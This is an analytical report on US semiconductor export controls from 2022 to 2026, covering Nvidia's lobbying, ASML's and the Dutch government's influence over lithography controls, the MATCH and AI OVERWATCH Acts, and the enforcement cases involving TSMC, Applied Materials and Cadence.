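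Nvidia also attacked its opponents. In September 2025 Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. Its sponsor was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) described an escalating lobbying fight over the measure. Nvidia presented it as a product of left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". The Senate included it in the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. Nvidia had lobbied for its removal with White House support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

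### Would the rules have changed anyway?

The table sets out the main decisions from 2022 to 2026 and whether each went Nvidia's way.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Did Nvidia get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips | Biden administration | No |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | Biden administration | No |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Biden administration | No |
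| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Trump administration | No |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn | Trump administration | Yes |
| July and August 2025 | H20 licences | Trump administration | Yes, for 15% of revenue |
| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act dropped | Congress, with White House support | Yes |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 licences | Trump administration | Yes, for 25% |
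| December 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act cleared for the defence bill | Leaders in Congress | No, though it is not yet law |

Nvidia dominated AI chips and made much the same case throughout this period, so neither its market position nor its arguments can explain why the results varied. The people making the decisions changed, but even under Trump, Nvidia lost in April 2025 and won in July. The biggest difference between those dates was the trade war with China.

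Several people have explained the July reversal as a bargain with China over rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. China controls most of the world's rare earth processing and had restricted exports. Lutnick said at the time that the H20 licences were part of the deal over magnets. Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the licences came out of the trade truce. Tahra Hoops, an economist at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told S&P Global that the United States was being forced "to trade away export controls" because it had no domestic source of the materials.

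One weakness of this explanation is that Beijing did not seem to want the H20 very much. Within weeks of the reversal, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. If Trump's negotiators were looking for something to offer, China would have valued the easing of other controls more, such as those on chipmaking machines. The trade talks may explain why the White House wanted to make a concession, and Nvidia's lobbying may help explain why it chose this one. That is an inference from the timing, and the evidence is stronger for the trade bargain than for the lobbying.

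The government's share of the revenue gave the White House another motive to allow the sales, which probably mattered more for the H200, where the share was larger. Some officials also independently believed that the United States gains when other countries depend on its technology. Nvidia encouraged that belief, but it would be hard to show that the company was the source of it.

The bargaining explanation was still current in September 2026, when Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping. Senate Democrats used the occasion to press Trump over export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). One of them, Elizabeth Warren, asked him to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

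Nvidia won permission from Washington to sell the H200 to China, but Beijing restricted the sales. In January 2026 Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country, and Beijing afterwards approved only some purchases. Faisal writes that by December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, although its licences still allowed it. The company's remaining sales in China, all of less advanced chips, came to $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, or about 2% of revenue. Either government can block a sale, and Nvidia had influence only over the American one.

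The American side was also unusually easy for one company to influence. The president can loosen export controls through the Commerce Department without a vote in Congress. Congress can reverse that decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In Tsebelis's terms, loosening the rules required the agreement of one veto player, while tightening them against the president's wishes required several. Nvidia needed only to persuade the White House and then keep Congress from acting.

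### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is now close to acting. In July 2026 Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill for the 2027 financial year, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill authorising military spending every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might fail alone.

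As Faisal describes it, the act would do three things:

- It would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips of Blackwell's class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- It would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

The same bill would also include the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips after export.

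The ban matters more for who could lift it than for how long it would last. The president can currently allow Blackwell sales through a Commerce Department rule, as he did with the H200. Under the bill, he would need Congress to change the law. If the bill passes this month, the ban will last until at least the middle of 2028, and Nvidia has already begun to ship Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin.

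In July, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them, Mills reports. The year before, the GAIN AI Act had also been in the Senate's bill but was dropped in the final negotiations. In mid-October, the two versions of the 2027 bill were heading for that same stage; the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

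Then, in November, news reports alleged that Huang had had a relationship with a woman whom US authorities suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed she was an agent and had never given her confidential information. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who expected the news to help the chip measures pass. Some of them already supported the measures and so had an interest in saying this.

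On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. The statement gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey C. Jones became the first chair of the board. The same day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

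The board reinstated Huang eleven days later by a unanimous vote. Nvidia said that it had consulted senior US government officials and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. It had also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. Such unusual help suggests that Nvidia kept its support in the White House while losing it in Congress.

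Supporting Nvidia has also become politically riskier for the administration. After the resignation, senior Democrats opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, first publicly signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed to enter the final defence bill. He gave it shortly before opening a hearing at which Huang testified. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut", Scott said there, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before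 the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Huang had softened his position by then. He wrote in his statement that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which was close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against that bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang also wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully".

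The AI OVERWATCH Act had already been in the Senate bill for four months when the scandal broke, but the scandal probably affected the final negotiations, where Nvidia had won the year before. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the wording could still change. Both houses must then pass the bill and Trump must sign it.

If it becomes law, the ban will bind the president more tightly than the 30-day review. Congress has long had a similar right to review foreign arms sales but has never blocked one that way, because the president can veto any resolution against a sale. Trump could also veto the defence bill. He vetoed that year's bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

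## How much say did ASML have over controls on chipmaking machines?

The limits on ASML's sales to China tightened at every step from 2019 to 2024, although ASML should have been the company best able to block a rule it disliked, because its products are much harder to replace than Nvidia's. Unlike Nvidia, it has two governments to win over, since the Dutch government issues its export licences and US law covers the American parts in its machines. ASML and the Dutch government did gain time, during which ASML sold China billions of euros' worth of machines.

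### Six steps, 2019 to 2024

| Date | Decision | ASML machines affected | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No more export licences for China | All EUV machines | Netherlands, under US pressure |
| June 2023 | Licence needed if overlay is 1.50 nanometres or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Netherlands |
| October 2023 | 0% de minimis rule for overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres | NXT:1970i and 1980i, if for advanced chips | United States |
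| January 2024 | Existing licences revoked | NXT:2050i and 2100i | Netherlands |
| September 2024 | Licence needed for overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Netherlands |
| December 2024 | Foreign direct product rule extended to chipmaking tools | Machines re-exported from third countries | United States |

The controls began with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered one in 2018, and the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale. The Dutch stopped granting EUV licences for China in 2019, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. This cost the company little, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel wanted about as many EUV machines as it could build.

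The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines mattered more, because Chinese chipmakers were already buying a lot of them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of eleven types of advanced chipmaking tool for which American companies had no foreign rivals. According to CSIS, this could have backfired, because Dutch and Japanese companies that had seen no profit in competing with the Americans might have started making these tools once the Americans left the Chinese market. China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Washington therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to promise that their companies would not fill the gap, and that they would stop selling China their own advanced lithography machines.

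The United States moved first partly to show that it would accept losses itself. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, called the October rules a "down payment". The rules also addressed a Dutch complaint that American companies were selling China etching and deposition tools that could help it print fine layers without EUV. A chipmaker without EUV can print one fine layer in several passes on a DUV machine, but the extra passes need extra etching and deposition.

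President Biden raised the DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. By the end of the month the United States had a deal with the Netherlands and Japan, which none of the three published. Some officials described it to CSIS as an "understanding" with details still to settle. The secrecy was meant to make Chinese retaliation less likely, but it made it easier to dispute what the Dutch had promised.

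The Dutch rule followed in June and set its limit by overlay, or alignment precision, which matters a great deal when a chipmaker prints one layer in several passes. It covered ASML's three most precise immersion models but not two older ones. In September the Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping controlled models until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November.

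In October Washington used the 0% de minimis rule to claim authority over the two older models, and it later complained about ASML's shipments. In November Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him the same month. The Dutch government revoked some of the licences in January 2024 and adopted the American limits on the older models in September. The December 2024 rules did not cover exports from the Netherlands but covered ASML machines re-exported from other countries.

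### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan used these negotiations to test whether owning a chokepoint gives a country leverage. Dylan defines leverage as the ability to alter or constrain a leading power's decisions through the unspoken risk that the country might withhold the product. ASML is a "most likely" case, chosen because it favours the theory. If even ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage, weaker chokepoints should give their owners less.

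Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments and coded the transcripts, for example by recording which reasons for American restraint each person mentioned. The interviews supported the view that without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted DUV machines when they did.

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch had leverage. The United States imposed the October 2022 controls as a "down payment", five months passed between the deal and the Dutch rule, and ASML kept shipping under licence after that. The 0% de minimis rule also helped the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them. Dylan doubts that most of this shows leverage, arguing that the United States would not have imposed its controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had also agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch withdrew the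 licences soon after Washington found out about them.

The United States could have applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML from the start, an option one former official called a "pistol on the table". Most former US officials said the government held back out of concern for the alliance, since Biden had come to office promising to repair relations with allies. They gave less weight to the worry that companies would design American parts out of their products. None named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason, and several said they should have pushed harder or moved faster.

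According to Dylan, leverage requires a product that the leading power can't easily replace, a favourable balance of losses, and the ability to withstand retaliation. The Netherlands met only the first condition. Stopping EUV deliveries would have hurt the United States badly, but it would also have hurt ASML's own business. Washington could have retaliated by cutting ASML off from American light sources, chips and design software, or by applying financial or security pressure.

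The study is a preview of a forthcoming paper, and its text does not say how many people Dylan interviewed. All the interviewees had left government, and people who now wish they had pushed harder may remember less fear than they felt. The negotiations also concerned DUV immersion machines, which Nikon also supplies, so they don't show how a threat to withhold EUV machines would have worked. No Dutch official seems to have made such a threat.

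A bigger problem is that the definition of leverage counts only the power that comes from threatening to withhold a product. The Americans held back because they valued Dutch goodwill, and that restraint still had drawbacks for them and benefits for ASML. They showed it more because the Netherlands was an ally than because it was home to a chokepoint, although Washington would hardly have spent months courting the Dutch over lithography if ASML had been based elsewhere.

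### What the delay was worth

China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of the company's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%. ASML reported machine sales of about €15.4 billion in 2022 and €21.9 billion in 2023. If the percentages apply to those totals, its machine sales to China rose from roughly €2.2 billion to €6.4 billion, an increase far larger than what any company in the chip industry spends on lobbying.

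The Dutch licences explain only part of this. Many of the machines China bought were models that no Dutch rule yet covered. ASML said it was filling old orders, which it could do because other customers had postponed theirs. Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling, as CSIS says they had been doing before October 2022. Stockpiling works only if the rules arrive slowly, and the United States said it had moved first in 2022 partly to prevent it. Each month between the deal and an effective rule was therefore worth more to ASML than an ordinary month of sales.

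ASML kept selling to China after the licences ended. In 2024 China bought 70% of the DUV immersion machines that ASML sold. The American rule covered the older models only if the buyer wanted them for advanced chips, so Chinese factories making less advanced chips could still order them.

It is harder to say how far ASML caused the delay. The timetable was agreed in advance, but somebody had to ask for it, and the Dutch had more reason than the Americans to want it slow. The autumn licences are clearer evidence. One former US official told Dylan that the Dutch commitment had somehow become "garbled or misunderstood", which suggests that ASML shipped more than Washington thought it had agreed to. The Dutch government was also surprised by how many machines went to China. ASML knew its own delivery schedule, but neither government seems to have followed it closely until the machines had left.

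ASML thus mainly gained delay, which the worked example with states A and B left out. China also gained, and for longer, because a lithography machine can work for decades. A later sales ban cannot recover machines already in Chinese factories, so American lawmakers have turned to restricting servicing.

### ASML's power at home

ASML is the largest company in the Netherlands, and the state has supported it since 1984, when the economics ministry helped set it up as a joint venture between Philips and ASM International. Subsidies paid for about half of its early research. In 2024 ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers, most of them in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. During the export talks, ASML and Dutch officials joined calls together and negotiated jointly with the Americans. Dylan's interviewees said this closeness was one source of Dutch leverage, and a small, technically able team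 of officials was another.

ASML showed its power at home most clearly over where it would expand, an issue that had little to do with exports. In early 2024 Wennink warned that Dutch plans to limit foreign workers and students would hurt the company, which recruits many of its engineers abroad. The region around its headquarters near Eindhoven was also short of housing, transport and electricity. In March Dutch newspapers reported that ASML was considering expanding in another country and that the cabinet had started a confidential effort, Project Beethoven, to keep its growth in the Netherlands. On 28 March the cabinet announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, technical education and the power grid in the region. A few weeks later ASML and the city of Eindhoven signed a letter of intent for a new site with room for about 20,000 employees.

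This is the kind of structural power Lindblom described. ASML did not need to block anything, because the government depended on its investment and so had good reason to ask what it wanted. But that power did not extend to export policy. The cabinet that announced the €2.5 billion in March had revoked ASML's licences in January. It could decide on the funding within the Netherlands, but on export licences it had to reckon with the United States, which had shown that it could write the rules for Dutch machines itself.

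### The MATCH Act

Since 2023 Washington has had a choice between persuading the Dutch and overriding them. The MATCH Act, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in April 2026, would remove most of that choice.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the chipmaking tools that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot make well enough, or in large enough numbers to meet 75% of their own demand. The list must include every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay.
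2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask each ally that makes such tools to stop selling them to those countries. The ally must also refuse licences for supplying or servicing the factories of certain Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei.
3. After 150 days, the departments report whether each ally has done so. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If an ally has not complied, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself, either by claiming authority over the ally's machines or by restricting the American components in them.

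The department could lift its controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules. The countrywide ban would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is somewhat softer. It allows 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, and the act would expire after five years. It also leaves the departments to decide which tools are chokepoints, rather than naming immersion machines itself.

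Either version of the bill would require officials to use a power they chose not to use. According to the interviews, concern for the alliance was ASML's main protection under Biden. Officials who deal with The Hague every week feel that concern more than legislators do. The White House has kept some distance from the bill. It told EU representatives that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited in 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

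The servicing rule may hurt China more than the sales ban. The Senate bill defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Lithography machines need this work constantly, and ASML's engineers have much of the skill it requires. Without those engineers, the machines China bought in 2023 and 2024 would probably become less precise and break down more often, though it is unclear how quickly Chinese engineers would learn to maintain them.

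ASML opposes the bill. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was paying to develop its own lithography machines long before this bill. The argument still has some merit, because a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little commercial reason to struggle with an inferior Chinese machine, and toolmakers improve by working with customers who use their machines every day. But ASML's machines help China make chips now, while Chinese machines are still catching up. The argument is also weaker for servicing than for sales, because China can't quickly replace the engineers who service the machines it already has.

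China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen from nearly a third in 2025 to about a fifth recently. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that in early December JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That is only about half of China's current share, so the bank may expect ASML to keep some Chinese business or replace part of it with sales to other customers.

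### Other toolmakers and governments

The bill's sponsors present it as help for American toolmakers. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office, quotes Senator Pete Ricketts as saying that American restrictions are stronger than those of allies and that this "puts American companies last". Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA would gain if their foreign competitors faced the same rules. But the bill would also tighten the rules on American tools, whether or not the allies followed. The companies therefore stand to gain a fairer share of a smaller Chinese market, and the sponsors' enthusiasm is not evidence that the companies support the bill.

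Japan's toolmakers are exposed too. Nikon sells immersion machines, Canon makes older kinds of lithography machine, and Tokyo Electron sells many other chipmaking tools. A rule that bound only ASML would send its Chinese customers to Nikon. The bill judges each supplier country separately and would apply American controls to any that held out, so neither ASML nor Nikon could profit for long from restrictions on the other.

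Dutch objections are as much about who decides on export controls as about what ASML would lose. The foreign ministry has called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". Dutch ministers had been to Washington twice by June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress to argue that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced an appeal of his own. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should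 settle export controls by consultation.

The Dutch had also tried to look like a reliable partner by joining Pax Silica in June 2026. This US-led group coordinates supply chains for chips and AI and aims to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia. The founding declaration of December 2025 is a political statement in which signatories undertake to work together on supply chains from minerals to data centres, look for joint investments, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It does not list goods that members must control or licences they must refuse.

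Darroch writes that the Dutch government hoped membership would persuade Congress that ASML needed no further restrictions. So far it has not, and it would not help under the bill, which would credit allies only for controls with the same practical effect as the American ones. A group with such loose commitments may help its members agree on future rules, but it does not protect the Dutch from American ones.

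The MATCH Act was still unsettled on 8 December. Congressional leaders had planned to attach it to the defence bill along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, but Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it. If it is left out of the defence bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. Gallego expects support for tighter controls to last, so a postponement would give ASML more time to sell and service machines, as in 2023, but would not remove the threat of new restrictions.

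### Did ASML or the Dutch government have a veto?

ASML fails the necessity test for every rule described here, because bans on sales and servicing require it only to stop doing something. Dutch customs can stop a machine at the border, and American prosecutors can punish ASML because it has factories and engineers in California and Connecticut. The company also has little ability to refuse. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and buys its light sources from its own American subsidiary, so open defiance could end its most profitable business. Governments could therefore easily override ASML if it resisted alone.

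ASML influenced the controls through the Dutch government, and the two usually took the same side, so their preferences are hard to tell apart. However, they fell out in November 2023. A US official told Dylan that Wennink blamed the Dutch government when the Americans complained. The government responded by revoking licences, which suggests that ASML could shape Dutch policy only as long as Dutch ministers were willing to accept US objections.

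Wennink also reportedly offered to spy on China. Whatever he meant, ASML's engineers do see inside Chinese chip factories, and no government could easily get that knowledge without them. ASML would have much more influence over a rule that depended on such information than it had over restrictions on sales.

The Dutch government came closer to having a veto than ASML did. The United States could legally have applied its own rules from the start without Dutch agreement, but it wanted help from Dutch licensing officers and customs, and it didn't want to give ASML a reason to redesign its machines without American parts. The Dutch could also legally refuse US requests. They left the older immersion models out of their June 2023 rule and kept them out for fifteen months. The Biden administration was reluctant to quarrel with an ally by overriding that refusal.

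The Dutch government had a conditional veto over the controls on ASML for less than a year. From January to October 2023, it largely decided how fast and how far the controls would go. In October, Washington overrode it on older models with a rule that took effect without Dutch consent. The Dutch revoked licences for newer models in January 2024, after the Americans complained about ASML's shipments. The only thing of value they regained by matching the US rule in September 2024 was the power to decide on the licences. The MATCH Act would let them keep that power only if they refused nearly every application.

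The Netherlands could try to deter an American override through the EU, which has a law that can forbid European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. ASML would then have to break either European or American law. The EU tried this over Iran in 2018, but SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks anyway.

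## How well do the companies enforce the rules they are given?

A government can enforce a ban on lithography machines largely by itself, because ASML ships only a few hundred a year and each is enormous. Chips and software are much harder to police. A customs officer who opens a box of processors can't tell who designed them or which data centre they will end up in, and design software crosses borders as a download. The companies know far more. A foundry has the customer's design and knows how many wafers were ordered, a toolmaker's engineers visit the factories that use its machines, and a software company knows who asks it for support. Export rules therefore make companies check their own customers, even though each check could lose them a sale.

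### The dies in Huawei's processors

The largest known failure of this arrangement happened at TSMC. American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies as its own products. In a 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million and wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies this way. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

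No public evidence shows that TSMC knew where the dies were going. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that a foundry can't tell from a design who created it or who will use it. But it argues that this order should have raised suspicion, because a die with tens of billions of transistors is very expensive to develop and Sophgo was a little-known company linked to a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. TSMC had both pieces of information but little incentive to ask more.

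TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after TechInsights found the die. The Japan Times (2025) reported in April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so $1 billion would be about the maximum on $500 million of wafers. In August 2026, 22 months after the discovery, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential".

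### What the foundry due diligence rule requires

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Until then, a customer could lie about a chip's specifications and final user, and the foundry could take its word. Now the foundry must presume that an advanced chip is restricted until it has evidence to the contrary.

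It starts with the manufacturing process. If a logic chip comes from the 16/14-nanometre generation or a newer one, the foundry must presume that it is an AI chip for data centres, which needs a licence to go anywhere in the world. The same presumption binds the independent companies that package chips. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to overcome it. In outline, any one of these is enough:

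- The designer has official clearance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved does the work and confirms the count.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Phone and laptop chips gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would eventually apply to them. AI processors nearly always need high-bandwidth memory, so the higher limit rarely applies to them.

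Designers can get clearance in two ways. Approved designers have passed a review by a committee of American officials. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek but no company from mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Authorised designers are companies from the United States, Taiwan and allied countries that have not yet been reviewed. They must give the foundry information about themselves and their customers, and the foundry reports to BIS on its sales to them.

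Authorised status was meant to be temporary, but BIS has struggled to keep up with applications. In April 2026 it moved the application deadline to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process them (BIS, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). After that date, applicants may keep the status for 180 days.

The rule covers packagers because a chip's final capability depends on packaging, which can combine several dies and add memory. A foundry that ships bare dies knows only part of what the customer is building.

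### One order at TSMC

Suppose that in early 2026 a Chinese chip designer without clearance asked TSMC to make a 100-square-millimetre driver-assistance chip for cars on its 7-nanometre process. TSMC would have had to presume that this was an AI chip, because the process is more advanced than 16 nanometres.

TSMC could then estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the density of the process. At 7 nanometres the density is about 90 million per square millimetre, which gives 9 billion for a die of 100 square millimetres. This is far below 30 billion, so if TSMC packaged the chip in Taiwan, the presumption would no longer apply and the ordinary performance limits would. A modest car chip would meet them, and TSMC could ship it without a licence.

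The limit is about 30 billion transistors, or about 330 square millimetres of 7-nanometre silicon. A die of 600 square millimetres would have about 54 billion transistors and would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Two dies of 200 square millimetres in one package would also exceed the limit, because the rule counts them together and they have 36 billion transistors between them. The foundry can calculate this without relying on anything the customer has told it. Sophgo's dies had tens of billions of transistors and would probably have exceeded the limit.

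Since 19 November 2026, the car chip would also need a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a new BIS rule that narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a licence. Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

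BIS also cut back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Some Chinese designers of AI chips had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the new rule took effect, a source told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. If TSMC applied the tests correctly, those chips were within the limits, as Nvidia's redesigned chips had been.

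### Applied Materials and Cadence

TSMC's failure was one of ignorance. In two other cases, people inside the company knew a good deal more.

In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials made 56 unlicensed shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million. They contained ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Applied's South Korean subsidiary had assembled the machines, reportedly from mostly American parts.

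The government's charging letter quotes Applied's internal messages, according to the trade site 3DTested. The day after the Commerce Department told the company about the licence requirement, a senior executive wrote that it needed to go into "hyper drive" on its Korean operations. BIS also alleges that staff discussed the risk of losing SMIC's business if shipments waited for licences. Applied may have believed that American rules did not cover machines assembled in South Korea, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff thinks the case raises significant questions about how companies should treat goods assembled abroad. But if Applied was unsure, it could have asked BIS before shipping.

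Applied settled in February 2026 for about $252 million, the legal maximum. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* explains that Applied must also carry out two audits, and that BIS can activate a suspended three-year ban on its exports if the company breaks the terms. According to Particle News, Applied said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action.

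In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls (Justice Department, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*). It had sold $45.3 million of design hardware, software and technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, according to Pan (2025). The university belongs to the Chinese military, and the United States had listed it in 2015 for its work on nuclear explosion simulations and military supercomputing. Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary dealt with the university under another name and concealed this from colleagues, including compliance staff. The compliance department may not have known who the customer was, but the sales staff did.

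Cadence paid net fines of $140.6 million. It got only a 20% reduction because it did not cooperate fully with investigators, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*.

The table compares these cases with an earlier one, in which Seagate, an American hard disk maker, settled in 2023 over its sales to Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The last column divides each penalty by the company's average daily revenue in the latest financial year before the penalty, except that it uses the year of the settlement for Seagate and 2024 for TSMC.

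| Company | Customer | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty divided by sales | Days of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 | 15 |
| Cadence | National University of Defense Technology | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 3.1 | 11 |
| Applied Materials | SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | 3 |
| TSMC | Sophgo | $500 million | None yet; $1 billion possible | 2.0 if imposed | 4 |

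A fine of twice the sales deters violations only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Applied keeps nearly half of each sale as gross profit, so the expected fine outweighs the profit only if that chance is above roughly one in four. Nobody outside these companies knows the real chance, because the public hears only about violations that are caught. The suspended export ban is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, since Applied makes most of its sales abroad.

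### Six weeks without design software

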